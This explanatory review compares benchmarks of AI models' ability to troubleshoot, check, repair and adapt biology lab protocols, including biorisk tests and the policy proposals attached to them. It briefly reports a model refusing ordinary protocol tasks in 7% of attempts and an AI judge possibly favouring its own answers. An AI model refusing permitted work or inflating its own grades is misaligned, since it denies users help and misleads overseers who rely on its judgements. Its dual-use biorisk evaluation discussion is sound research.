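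SecureBio explains o3's win by likening a model to a group of experts. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed was right, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Models are trained on the work of many specialists and seem to reproduce what most of them would say. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the comparison with a lone expert look less fair. The result is no less important for a beginner, who is unlikely to have a panel of virologists to ask. About 6% of experts did at least as well as o3 in 2025, but a year later SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test.

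As with BioLP-bench, the low human score might also mean that many answer keys are wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, agree that the questions are close to the limits of expert consensus. But given the review process, they think it implausible that half the questions are faulty. For the same reason, they reject a statement in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card that the VCT was saturated. Models had outscored the experts, but the best score was only 43.8%.

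The models' scores also support the answer keys. If the keys were mostly arbitrary, o3 could hardly have matched 44% of them, since coin-flipping matches under 2% on six-statement questions. But the scores can't rule out a mistake that the reviewers and the models share. Expert review shows what virologists believe would fix an experiment, and they may sometimes all be wrong.

A written test also doesn't measure a scientist's manual skill. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and say that multiple-choice tests generally miss it, although they suspect that sceptics overstate its importance. Donoughe replies that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He gives no figures for this and says SecureBio is still working out how much expertise is truly tacit.

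Finally, a virologist has already picked out the relevant details for every question. SecureBio concedes that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. The VCT can't show whether they do, even when novices take it with AI help. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, mentions a related limit: the VCT covers only a single question and answer. A colleague helping with a failed experiment would ask follow-up questions, such as what the cells looked like the day before.

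### What the makers wanted done

SecureBio concluded that expert-level troubleshooting help is dual-use. It proposed that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to help someone cause mass harm, such as detailed protocols for growing organisms that require the two highest levels of laboratory containment. Legitimate researchers would keep access, with more oversight. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* suggests controlling this access with know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its users are before giving them the restricted abilities.

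The AI Frontiers commentary, by the Center's director Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, has the fullest list of proposals. New accounts would get a filtered model by default, and researchers could have the filters removed after vetting. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, would screen for dangerous genetic sequences. Developers would also let only people they had vetted use AI agents with expert virology skills, since an agent can carry out steps that a chatbot can only describe.

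Hendrycks and Hiscott add that safeguards can take months to build. A developer has to define what the model should refuse, create examples to train it on, and build and test filters across all its products. If that work begins only after a test shows danger, the model may already be in public use. Models had been outscoring the median expert on the VCT for over a year by the time anyone could measure it, which supports their point. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* draws the same lesson and calls for more rigorous testing before launch.

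The test's makers sent their results to the leading AI companies months before publication. According to Chow, xAI published a risk framework that mentioned possible virology safeguards, and OpenAI said it had added protections to its newest models. Anthropic reported its models' VCT scores without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who did not help make the test, told Chow that voluntary action was not enough and that testing before release should be mandatory.

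The VCT supports these proposals only indirectly, because it leaves out the most hazardous methods. The case for restricting help with those methods assumes that a model good at ordinary virology is also good at dangerous virology. That seems reasonable, since SecureBio chose methods close to the worrying ones. But in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say it is an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

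In 2025 most of the burden of such restrictions on legitimate researchers was still to come. SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model that matched their VCT performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work.

### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio, had commented on a draft of OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI's changes in response included a new troubleshooting test, evidently TroubleshootingBench, that could not have leaked into training data.

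Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had personally used, with precise steps, equipment and reagents. Any protocol adapted from a publication had to differ significantly from the published version in at least several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol. After independent experts reviewed the material, OpenAI had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

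Each question is built around a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the procedure and describes the resulting failure. OpenAI's example is poor homogenisation, which means the sample wasn't properly broken up and evenly mixed. In the plasmid procedure, the student might shake the tube hard after the cells have broken open, which shreds the bacterium's main DNA and lets it contaminate the plasmid. She could make this mistake even if every number in her protocol were right. The person or model answering must write a short answer and has no options to choose from.

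Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score. o3 scored highest of the models but still fell below the threshold.

### Why the two tests disagreed

Differences between the models can't explain the disagreement, because o3 fell short of the human baseline on one set of troubleshooting questions and beat it on another. The second result comes from the same *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, in which OpenAI also reports scores on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Every model tested scored above the human average of 40%, and o3 again scored highest.

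Part of the explanation is that TroubleshootingBench compared models with an 80th-percentile expert, while the VCT compared them with the average expert. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed an 80th-percentile threshold on the VCT too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would only just have passed. But o3 beat 94% of the VCT's experts and would have passed easily, so for o3 there must be another reason.

The answer format is an obvious possible explanation, since o1-preview matched people on ProtocolQA when given answer options but fell behind them without options. But Ho and Berg point out that on the VCT, models scored lower in the multiple-response format than on open-ended questions. The experts took only the multiple-response version. If all-or-nothing scoring lowers people's scores more than models' scores, perhaps because people get tired and overlook a statement, it would still widen the models' lead.

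The type of know-how probably matters most. Several virologists had to agree on each VCT answer, which favours problems that many laboratories have met, and such shared experience tends to appear in papers and forums. A TroubleshootingBench question concerns one scientist's own version of a protocol, and the answer is the mistake that its author had in mind, so wide reading helps less. The experts also found the questions difficult, and even the third best of the 12 got only about a third of them right, but they could draw on having seen similar steps fail.

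To separate these explanations properly, someone would have to give the same experts and models both sets of questions in the same format. If the last explanation is right, a scientist in 2025 could expect better advice from o3 about a failure that many laboratories have had than about one specific to her own protocol.

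## Detecting errors without false alarms, and repairing them

In the tests described so far, the model is told that something has gone wrong. A scientist about to use a downloaded protocol has no failed result to explain. She wants to know whether the protocol is sound, and often it will be.

Checking a protocol can involve four separate tasks. For the student's plasmid protocol, these are judging whether the protocol is faulty, locating the error in the wash step, identifying the kind of error (a missing step), and writing a corrected version that adds the ethanol and changes nothing else. A model that labeled every protocol faulty would be right about the student's without detecting that the ethanol was missing.

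Measuring detection requires at least two numbers. Recall is the share of faulty protocols that a model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound protocols that it wrongly flags. If a model flags eight of ten faulty protocols and four of ten sound ones, its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 40%. Users often care more about precision, the share of flags that are right. In this example, precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%. All three measures also work for individual steps.

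### A true-or-false test on single steps

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built *BioProBench* from 26,933 protocols from six sources, including protocols.io and *Nature Protocols*, which they turned into more than 550,000 practice and test items. They have since cut the collection to 22,413 protocols for licensing reasons. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the work in 2026.

One of its tasks is called "error correction", but the model doesn't have to correct anything. It sees one step, with some context such as the steps before and after, and answers true or false. It also doesn't have to search a protocol for errors, because the question points to a particular step. In about half the items, a language model has made a small change to a quantity, a reagent or an operation. Biologists with PhDs checked every item in the test set.

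The ten models in the main results date from early 2025 or before, and they did poorly, with accuracy between 56% and 65% when guessing would get about 50%. The best of them did somewhat better (70%) on multiple-choice questions about a protocol's contents. On those questions, models had more trouble with numbers than with operations. The best model put shuffled steps back in completely correct order 52% of the time.

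Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 16% of the altered steps, so it would be of little use as a safety check, but 80% of its flags were right. DeepSeek-R1 caught 66%, and 62% of its flags were right. If half the steps are faulty, these figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged about 4% of the good steps and DeepSeek-R1 about 41%.

Liu and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and they report a large gain for some. The clearest case is QwQ-32B, whose F1 score, a single number combining precision and recall, rose from 59% to 71%. Mostly, though, the model had become more likely to report an error, whether or not there was one. Its recall rose from 54% to 89%, but its implied false-alarm rate also rose, from 29% to 61%, and its accuracy barely changed (63% to 64%).

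A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When a second AI model compared the reasons given with the actual errors, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest agreement score, at 45%, and QwQ-32B scored 23%. Human experts agreed with the AI judge on 94% of a sample of 200 answers, so judging errors probably don't explain the low scores.

A search tool that retrieved passages from the protocol collection raised accuracy on the true-or-false task from 65% to 82% and recall from 51% to 84%, without increasing false alarms. But the test items came from the same collection, so the tool may sometimes have retrieved the unaltered step. On the LAB-Bench protocol questions, which did not come from that collection, the tool added only four points.

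### Whole protocols, some of them sound

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave newer models complete protocols and asked whether each contained a substantive error. Their test set, released in October 2026, has 2,649 protocols of up to seven steps, 1,304 of which contain an error. BioPRM itself is a small checker they trained for this task.

| | Faulty protocols flagged (recall) | Sound protocols flagged (false alarms) |
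|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-flash | 49% | 16% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% |

None of the general-purpose models in the table both caught most of the errors and left most of the sound protocols alone, except arguably Kimi K2.5, which wrongly flagged one in three sound protocols. The models that caught about three quarters of the errors raised many false alarms, and those that raised fewer missed half the errors.

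The gap between GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 is probably not meaningful. Shao and colleagues describe all the models as tested on the same set, but the percentages for GPT-6-luna and DeepSeek-flash fit a sample of 265 protocols, a tenth of that set. If so, GPT-6-luna flagged 85 of 113 faulty protocols and 65 of 152 sound ones, and both rates have a margin of error of about eight points either way. Its false-alarm rate is worryingly high even at the low end of that range, about 35%.

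The test may also understate what AI could do in late 2026. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 were available, and the tested models had to answer with a single digit and no explanation. A scientist would normally ask what was wrong and could then judge the answer.

Shao and colleagues built BioPRM by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 22,423 labelled protocols. They also used about 10,600 matched pairs, each with a sound protocol and a copy with one altered detail, to teach it to rate the altered step as more suspect than the original. Before this training, the model flagged only 9% of the faulty protocols. BioPRM outputs a score, so they could choose the threshold for a flag. A laboratory could lower that threshold to catch more errors or raise it to reduce false alarms.

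BioPRM outperforms the general models partly because it was trained on errors like those in the test. Language models produced both sets of errors by the same methods, so BioPRM could learn what such changes tend to look like. Shao and colleagues kept the same question from appearing in both sets, but they did not check whether questions in the two sets drew on the same source document. They say natural errors and longer procedures should be tested next.

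Locating the error was harder for the general models. GPT-6-luna flagged 57% of the faulty steps, and only 41% of its flags were right. BioPRM flagged 70%, and 85% of its flags were right. Accuracy is almost useless here, because a checker that never flagged anything would be correct on 88.5% of the steps in the test set, slightly more than GPT-6-luna's 88.3%.

False alarms on single steps also add up over a whole protocol. GPT-6-luna wrongly flagged 8.4% of sound steps. If it did so independently at each step, it would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of sound 30-step protocols (1 − 0.916³⁰). Even BioPRM, with a rate of 1.6%, would do so in nearly 40% of them.

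### How many flags are right?

About half the protocols in the BioPRM test are faulty, presumably far more than in a well-run laboratory. Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 protocols with GPT-6-luna and 100 of them are faulty. With 75% recall and a 43% false-alarm rate, the model would flag about 75 of the faulty protocols and about 385 of the 900 sound ones. Roughly one in six of those 460 flags would be correct.

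In general, if *b* is the share of protocols that are faulty (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If half the protocols were faulty, the same model would have a precision of about 64%. When errors are rare, most flags fall on sound protocols because there are so many more of them. BioPRM would do better in the imagined laboratory, with about 80 correct flags and 84 wrong ones, provided that it performed as well there as on its own test.

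A pass from GPT-6-luna is more informative than a flag. The model would pass 540 of the 1,000 protocols, and only 25 of those would be faulty, so a protocol that passes has about a 5% chance of containing an error, compared with 10% before the check.

Even if only one flag in six is correct, the flags may well be useful to an experienced scientist. If she needs ten minutes to check each one, she spends about an hour for every real error she finds, and a failed experiment can easily waste a week of her time. A beginner who can't tell a good objection from a bad one is worse off, because he may wrongly change a protocol that would have worked.

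### Some false alarms may be real defects

A false alarm in these tests is a flag on a protocol that the test makers labelled sound, and the labels can be wrong. Many of the protocols came from SciRecipe, a set of more than 12,000 structured protocols that Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*. Shao and colleagues took its reference protocols as correct without reviewing them again. Two reviewers with biological expertise checked the protocols from other sources. Nobody ran the experiments, and Shao and colleagues say that a reference protocol does not guarantee success.

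Condensing a procedure into seven steps or fewer also removes detail. The models were instructed not to count omitted optional details as errors, but people could reasonably disagree about which details are optional. A model that flags a missing incubation time might be applying a stricter standard than the one used for the labels.

Bad labels would have to be very common to explain the results, though. If one in five of the "sound" protocols had a real defect and GPT-6-luna caught three quarters of those, its false-alarm rate on the truly sound ones would still be about 35%. Label errors would also make BioPRM look more accurate than it is, because it was trained on labels made in the same way and so learned to pass the same unnoticed defects.

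### Naming an error and repairing it

A scientist who knows that a protocol is faulty still needs a version that works. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, built a test of this in October 2026. LabCompiler is a system that turns written protocols into instructions for laboratory robots and people, and it tries to repair a protocol before anyone or anything carries it out. The test has 2,000 protocols with one introduced error each, divided equally among four kinds:

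- **A wrong value or reagent.** The plasmid protocol gives 47 °C for growing the bacteria.
- **A missing step.** Nobody adds ethanol to the wash.
- **A contradiction between steps.** The student prepares eight samples, but a later step gives quantities for 12.
- **A vague instruction.** The last step calls for "an appropriate amount" of liquid instead of 50 microlitres.

The model has to name the kind of error and write a corrected protocol without being given a list of possible remedies. Two AI judges compare the repair with a reference version and give it 2 points if it is full, 1 if it is partly correct, and 0 if the defect remains or the repair introduces a serious new error. Li and colleagues convert the average score to a scale of 0 to 100. Human experts re-marked 30% of the answers without seeing the judges' scores, and their averages differed from the judges' by less than two points.

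Claude Opus 5 identified the correct type of error about 65% of the time and scored 45 on repair. The table compares it with the full LabCompiler system, which runs on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Kind of error | Claude Opus 5, named | Claude Opus 5, repair score | LabCompiler, named | LabCompiler, repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 79% | 61 | 86% | 64 |
| Missing step | 78% | 39 | 94% | 44 |
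| Contradiction between steps | 54% | 56 | 67% | 72 |
| Vague instruction | 47% | 25 | 64% | 35 |
| Average | 65% | 45 | 78% | 54 |

Partial repairs earn half marks, so Claude Opus 5's repair score of 45 means that it fully repaired somewhere between almost none and 45% of the protocols. At best, it left more than half with a remaining or new defect. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 43 on repair but got 83% on ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions.

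The gap between naming an error and repairing it was largest for missing steps. LabCompiler recognised 94% of them as missing steps but scored only 44 for restoring them. A reader can fairly easily notice that two steps don't connect and that something must happen between them. Repairing the gap requires the correct operation, position and quantities, and the protocol no longer contains that information.

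The pattern reversed for contradictions, where Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher on repair than on naming. The rest of the protocol usually shows how the inconsistent step should read, so a model can repair the error without naming it correctly. For example, it can change 12 samples back to eight but label the mistake a "wrong value" instead of a contradiction.

The low scores for vague instructions are less clearly the models' fault. If a protocol calls for an appropriate amount of buffer, the original amount may be impossible to recover, and a careful colleague would ask the author. LabCompiler can leave the amount unresolved for a person to decide. The marking scheme gives no points if the defect remains, so a plausible guess will probably score higher than a question to the author.

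Other published scores combine these abilities in one number. On Anthropic's private test of detecting and fixing protocol errors, Claude Opus 5 scored 61.1% in July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 62.3% and Claude Mythos 5 66.7%. The models could search the web. A single score for both tasks doesn't show whether a model missed the errors or found them but failed to fix them.

### Checking the repair and remembering past ones

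DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone averaged 36 on repair. The same model reached 47 inside LabCompiler, and 54 once it could use stored experience from earlier repairs.

The model marks suspect passages and proposes the smallest change that would correct them. A check then compares the new version with the original to determine whether the change fixes the defect, keeps everything else, and leaves the steps consistent with each other. If the new version fails, the model gets the original, its own attempt and the problems found, and tries again. After 12 rounds without success, the system marks the protocol as unresolved.

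Li and colleagues compared the loop with a single attempt on 400 of the protocols. The average repair score was 41 with a single attempt and 47 with the loop. Almost all the gain came from contradictions, where scores rose 10 points, and wrong values or reagents, where they rose 9. Scores rose 3 points for vague instructions and 2 for missing steps. Rechecking helps when the protocol contains something to check against, but it can't supply missing facts.

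LabCompiler built its stored experience by trying to repair 400 other faulty protocols, comparing its repairs with the reference versions, and writing notes on recurring patterns. The model itself did not change. The average repair score rose from 47 to 50 with half of these examples and to 54 with all of them. The score was still rising, so more examples might have helped further.

Every protocol in this test has an error, so the test does not show what the system would do to a sound one. The comparison with the original should limit the damage, since it rejects unexplained changes. But if the model wrongly identifies a value as faulty, it can give that as its explanation for changing it. A repair system with GPT-6-luna's false-alarm rate would try to repair about 385 of the 900 sound protocols in the imagined laboratory, and Li and colleagues did not measure how many would still be sound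 afterwards.

### Do natural errors behave differently?

Li and colleagues also tested 259 natural errors from protocols that student teams had written for iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Experts read the protocols, picked out the mistakes and wrote corrections.

On natural errors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the kind of error less often than on introduced ones (44% against 51%) but scored slightly higher on repair (40 against 36). The repair difference is small enough to be chance, and the two sets may contain the four kinds of error in different proportions. Still, these results show no sign that natural errors are much harder to repair, which is mildly reassuring about benchmarks that rely on introduced ones.

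The stored experience also helped with natural errors, even though it came entirely from introduced ones. It raised LabCompiler's rate of naming natural errors from 54% to 77% and its repair score from 46 to 56, which suggests that introduced errors have something in common with the mistakes students make. Li and colleagues also say that their system's advantage is larger on natural errors. Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, that is true for naming, where the lead grew from 27 points to 33, but not for repair, where it shrank slightly from 18 points to 16.

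The natural errors are tidier than those in a typical laboratory because the experts kept only protocols with one clear main defect, a defensible correction and a place in the same four categories. They also found the errors by reading, so the set leaves out mistakes that show up only when the experiment fails. Many of the changes scientists make to protocols, like those behind the tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), are adaptations to a different sample or machine rather than corrections, and the original protocol may have had nothing wrong with it.

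## Errors models make when they write or adapt protocols

When a model writes a protocol from scratch, or adapts a sound one to a new sample or machine, any error in the result is an advice error, because there was no existing mistake to find. Test makers can't list these errors in advance. They also can't simply compare the answer with a correct version, because two good protocols for the same job may differ at nearly every step.

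These tests grade protocols with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. Experts would take far too long to mark thousands of protocols this way, so an AI judge usually does it.

### How a rubric produces a score

In *BenchBench-Protocol*, the judge considers one criterion at a time and gives 2 for full credit, 1 for partial credit or 0 for none. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ* and mark *sᵢ*, then

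score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / (2 × Σ *wᵢ*)

Suppose the plasmid student asks a model to adapt her procedure from 2 millilitres of culture to 20. A hypothetical rubric might give 4 points for scaling up the solutions that break open and neutralise the cells, 3 for a larger column, 2 for a larger tube and 1 for keeping the final volume small. A model that did everything except scale up the solutions would earn 60% of the points, but the procedure would probably fail, so the score shouldn't be read as the chance that the protocol works.

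UK AISI's rubric for whole protocols is meant to track that chance more closely. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a scale from 0 to 10 where each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The judge works upwards and stops at the first requirement the answer fails. UK AISI calls a protocol feasible if it scores at least 5, and a protocol that scores lower lacks something essential. The judge grades each answer ten times, and the median is the final score. If the rubric treated the unscaled solutions as an essential omission, the student's 60% protocol could not reach 5.

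Under this method, an answer that misses one early requirement scores 2 however good the rest is. To distinguish between failed protocols, the judge also awards partial credit, much as in BenchBench-Protocol.

### What an AI judge can miss

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, reproduces the instructions that UK AISI gives the judge of its shorter answers, which tell it to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and bring in nothing from outside. This keeps the marking consistent, but it can miss errors in a model's advice. If a model's plasmid protocol met every criterion but also told the student to throw away the last few drops, which hold the DNA, a judge looking only for the listed points might give it full marks. The instructions do let the judge mark a "critically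 misleading" answer as incorrect, but the judge has to notice the problem first.

Pencharz and colleagues warn that the judge also gives low scores to valid methods that the rubric doesn't mention. The judge can't check facts, and it occasionally credits an answer with information the answer doesn't contain.

Their worked example is the harmless task of writing instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. The AI judge rated 86% of o1-preview's answers feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of passing answers from several models and marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the protocol used a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) where the rubric required a named one. The experts applied the rubric strictly, so the judge was clearly lenient by that standard, but the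 protocols might still have worked. Pencharz and colleagues question how much naming the vector matters.

Other checks have gone better. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen measure agreement between UK AISI's judge and human experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They typically get 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes a blind comparison in which three wet-lab scientists ranked protocols from seven AI systems. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.929 with the AI judge's. With seven systems and no ties, this means the two rankings differed only by swaps within two pairs of adjacent systems.

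A judge can rank systems correctly and still score them all too high. Benchling tested this for BenchBench-Protocol by having Claude Opus 5 re-mark 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra, the official judge, had already marked. The two judges gave the same mark 81% of the time, and their marks almost never differed by more than one level. The order of the nine models barely changed, but Opus 5 gave every model a higher score, by 5.7 points on average, and none of the nine confidence intervals for the difference included zero. This seems inconsistent with the paper's main text, which reports no significant scoring differences between the judges.

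Opus 5 raised its own score the most, by 10.6 points. That may be favouritism, but the increases also tended to be larger for models that had scored well under Terra, perhaps because better answers contain more nearly correct points that a lenient judge would credit. Terra was also one of the models tested, and there's little sign that it favoured itself. Its score rose by 4.8 points under Opus 5, close to the average, and it should have risen less than the others if Terra had inflated it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen likewise found no evidence that UK AISI's judges favoured their own answers.

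### Adapting a published protocol

Benchling released BenchBench-Protocol in August 2026. Benchling's researchers compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. The model receives a published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist would ask it. It can search the internet and answers in free text. Answers earn credit for including the change the scientist made and for adjusting the later steps it affects. If a scientist switched to a column with a smaller capacity, for instance, she would also have to split her sample and prepare more of the wash. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years' laboratory experience reviewed each task.

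By rubric weight, only 14 of the tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting the procedure. Another 38 are mainly about checking a plan, 35 about interpreting a measurement, 29 about troubleshooting and 23 about what to record. The overall score therefore mostly reflects judgement about a modified experiment, and is a weaker measure of how often a model would write a wrong volume.

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56.8% to 61.5%. The other eight models scored between 34.1% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 47.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol). These are averages over ten attempts at each task.

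Models lost some credit for reasons unrelated to biology. GLM 5.2 formatted its answer badly in 12% of attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused in 7%. All of these attempts scored zero. If the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, GLM 5.2 would have scored about 42% on its valid answers, compared with 37% overall. Adjusting every model's score this way would move GLM 5.2 from eighth place to fifth.

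Nobody gave the tasks to human experts, so it isn't clear whether 59% is better or worse than a good scientist would do. Benchling chose difficult tasks, and models may do better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. The models also had to answer in one turn, and might lose fewer points if they could first ask which centrifuge the student has.

### The best of ten attempts

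A scientist could ask the same question several times and use the best answer. To estimate how much this might help, Benchling repeatedly drew some of the ten attempts at random and averaged the highest score from each draw. Opus 5's expected score rose from 59.2% with one attempt to 65.1% with two, 71.4% with five and 75.3% with all ten, which is still about a quarter short of full credit.

Models whose answers vary more gain more from repeated attempts. Kimi K3 scored 45.7% with one attempt, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but reached 62.8% with ten, compared with 57.5% for Sol. Sol's answers were more consistent and followed the protocol's constraints more closely, while some of Kimi K3's were weaker and others more complete. Kimi K3 may be the better choice for someone who can tell the good answers from the weak ones, but a beginner who takes the first answer would not benefit from the variation.

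The best-of-ten score assumes that the scientist always picks the answer the judge would score highest, without seeing the rubric. A scientist who picked at random would still average 59.2% with Opus 5, however many answers she collected. Chance differences in marking also raise the best-of-ten score, because ten equally good answers would get slightly different marks and only the highest counts. However, a weaker answer may include a point that the best one missed, so a skilled reader who combined several answers might score above 75%.

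### Choosing the most likely cause or the best option

Benchling's researchers read through the failures and found that models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at judging what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. The researchers attribute the weaker judgment to missing tacit knowledge.

The plasmid example suggests why ranking causes by likelihood would matter. A manual lists the possible causes of an empty tube but seldom gives their frequencies, while a student's supervisor knows from experience that the cause in their laboratory is nearly always the wash step. A model that lists all the causes correctly but recommends checking the wrong one first has still made a mistake, and the student loses a day.

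In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes three kinds of failure. Models accepted a measurement without considering how the instrument was calibrated, treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. He attributes these failures to training on the clean results in published papers and thinks models need to learn from real experiments, including messy ones. Singhal co-founded Benchling, which offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The diagnosis is also based on reading failed answers rather than on an experiment.

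*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench), a small experiment from another company, Gamow Labs, complicates the explanation. The researchers gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 40.8%.

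Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint on each of five decisions that every agent had gotten wrong. The hints pointed to evidence the model already had without stating the answer, and it got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the experiment that the laboratory considered most important but ranked it second. Given a hint to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a bystander, GPT-6 Astra met 15 of that task's 20 criteria, up from 4 without the hint.

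So the model had the biological facts but did not use them. The hints, however, showed which facts deserved attention. Knowing that is a large part of what an experienced scientist contributes, and a beginner couldn't have written the hints. Five decisions with one attempt each are also thin evidence, and Gamow Labs sells this kind of task to AI developers.

### UK AISI's more favourable results

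UK AISI gives a much more positive assessment in its December 2025 report, which covers models released up to October of that year. It first saw models write feasible protocols for its long-form biology tasks in late 2024. Such protocols take a human expert several hours to write. UK AISI also had some of the protocols carried out in a wet lab, which makes its rubric more credible than one never checked against an experiment. It doesn't report how many protocols it tested this way, how it chose them or how many worked.

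AI also helped people without the relevant expertise write a protocol for recovering a virus, a dual-use procedure. In a UK AISI study, those with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible protocol than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI doesn't give the success rates, but they would differ by less than a factor of 4.7 because the figure compares odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, with a range of 41% to 66%. If half the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the AI group would have.

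The advantage also depends on what resources the group without AI has. In a similar computer-based study, Scale AI found that non-experts with AI outperformed an internet-only group on nearly all tasks. The exception was a long-form virology task, probably because participants were given a key paper. A laboratory trial with novices is a harder test because they have to carry out what they read.

UK AISI found that the best models scored up to 90% higher than experts at troubleshooting support. Experts scored 44%, so the best models scored about 84% (0.44 × 1.9) and still missed about a sixth of the credit. The questions are open-ended and cover problems that often come up in experiments, and AI models grade the answers. On questions that include photographs, such as identifying colonies in a dish, models outscored experts only in mid-2025. Experts had scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three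 tasks.

The experts' score of 44% may be too low. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when UK AISI paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some gave a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. UK AISI now asks colleagues to look for such loopholes before large studies, and works with people it knows where it can. It is unknown whether such answers affected the 44%. Even if careful experts had scored 60%, the best models would still have been well ahead.

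UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse and doesn't name the models. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the questions are typical, whether the rubrics favour long answers, or whether the leniency in the petunia example persisted in later tasks. UK AISI says that validating its AI judges is still a significant focus.

### LifeSciBench and the 70% threshold

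OpenAI's LifeSciBench, released in June 2026, has 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists and graded on an average of 25 criteria each. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues report each model's average share of credit and its pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which it earned at least 70% of the credit. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the credit but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

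OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind had a 30.7% pass rate in design and optimisation, the category that covers protocols, experiments and molecules. This was among the lowest of its pass rates across the seven categories. Troubleshooting is in a different category, with quality control and feasibility checks. Neither protocols nor troubleshooting has its own score, so the results are only weak evidence about protocol errors.

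GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of the tasks that required a number and 24.0% of those that required an exact sequence or chemical structure. OpenAI points out that such answers leave less room for partial credit. Most steps in a laboratory protocol contain a number, so a protocol also leaves little room for partly correct answers. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those that came with files or links.

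On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the credit on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. Its answers to these tasks often identified the right evidence but missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete, so a reader could easily mistake them for good answers.

An answer can pass even if its procedure wouldn't work. In one published task, the model must plan how to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a plasmid. The pieces join only if their short single-stranded ends match. An answer loses 6 of the rubric's 100 points for a wrong end on one piece, or 8.5 if it also misstates the junction. With no other mistakes, it would score at least 91.5% and pass easily, even though the plasmid would not assemble.

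Liu and colleagues had independent experts re-mark a sample of answers to check the automated scores, but they give no agreement figures. OpenAI built the test and made three of the five models tested, including the highest-scoring one.

### Why the pictures differ so much

| Test | Best result | What the number measures | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI troubleshooting | about 84% | Credit on common laboratory problems | 44% |
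| BenchBench-Protocol | 59.2% | Credit on difficult changes to real protocols | None |
| LifeSciBench | 57.6% | Credit on research tasks of all kinds | None |
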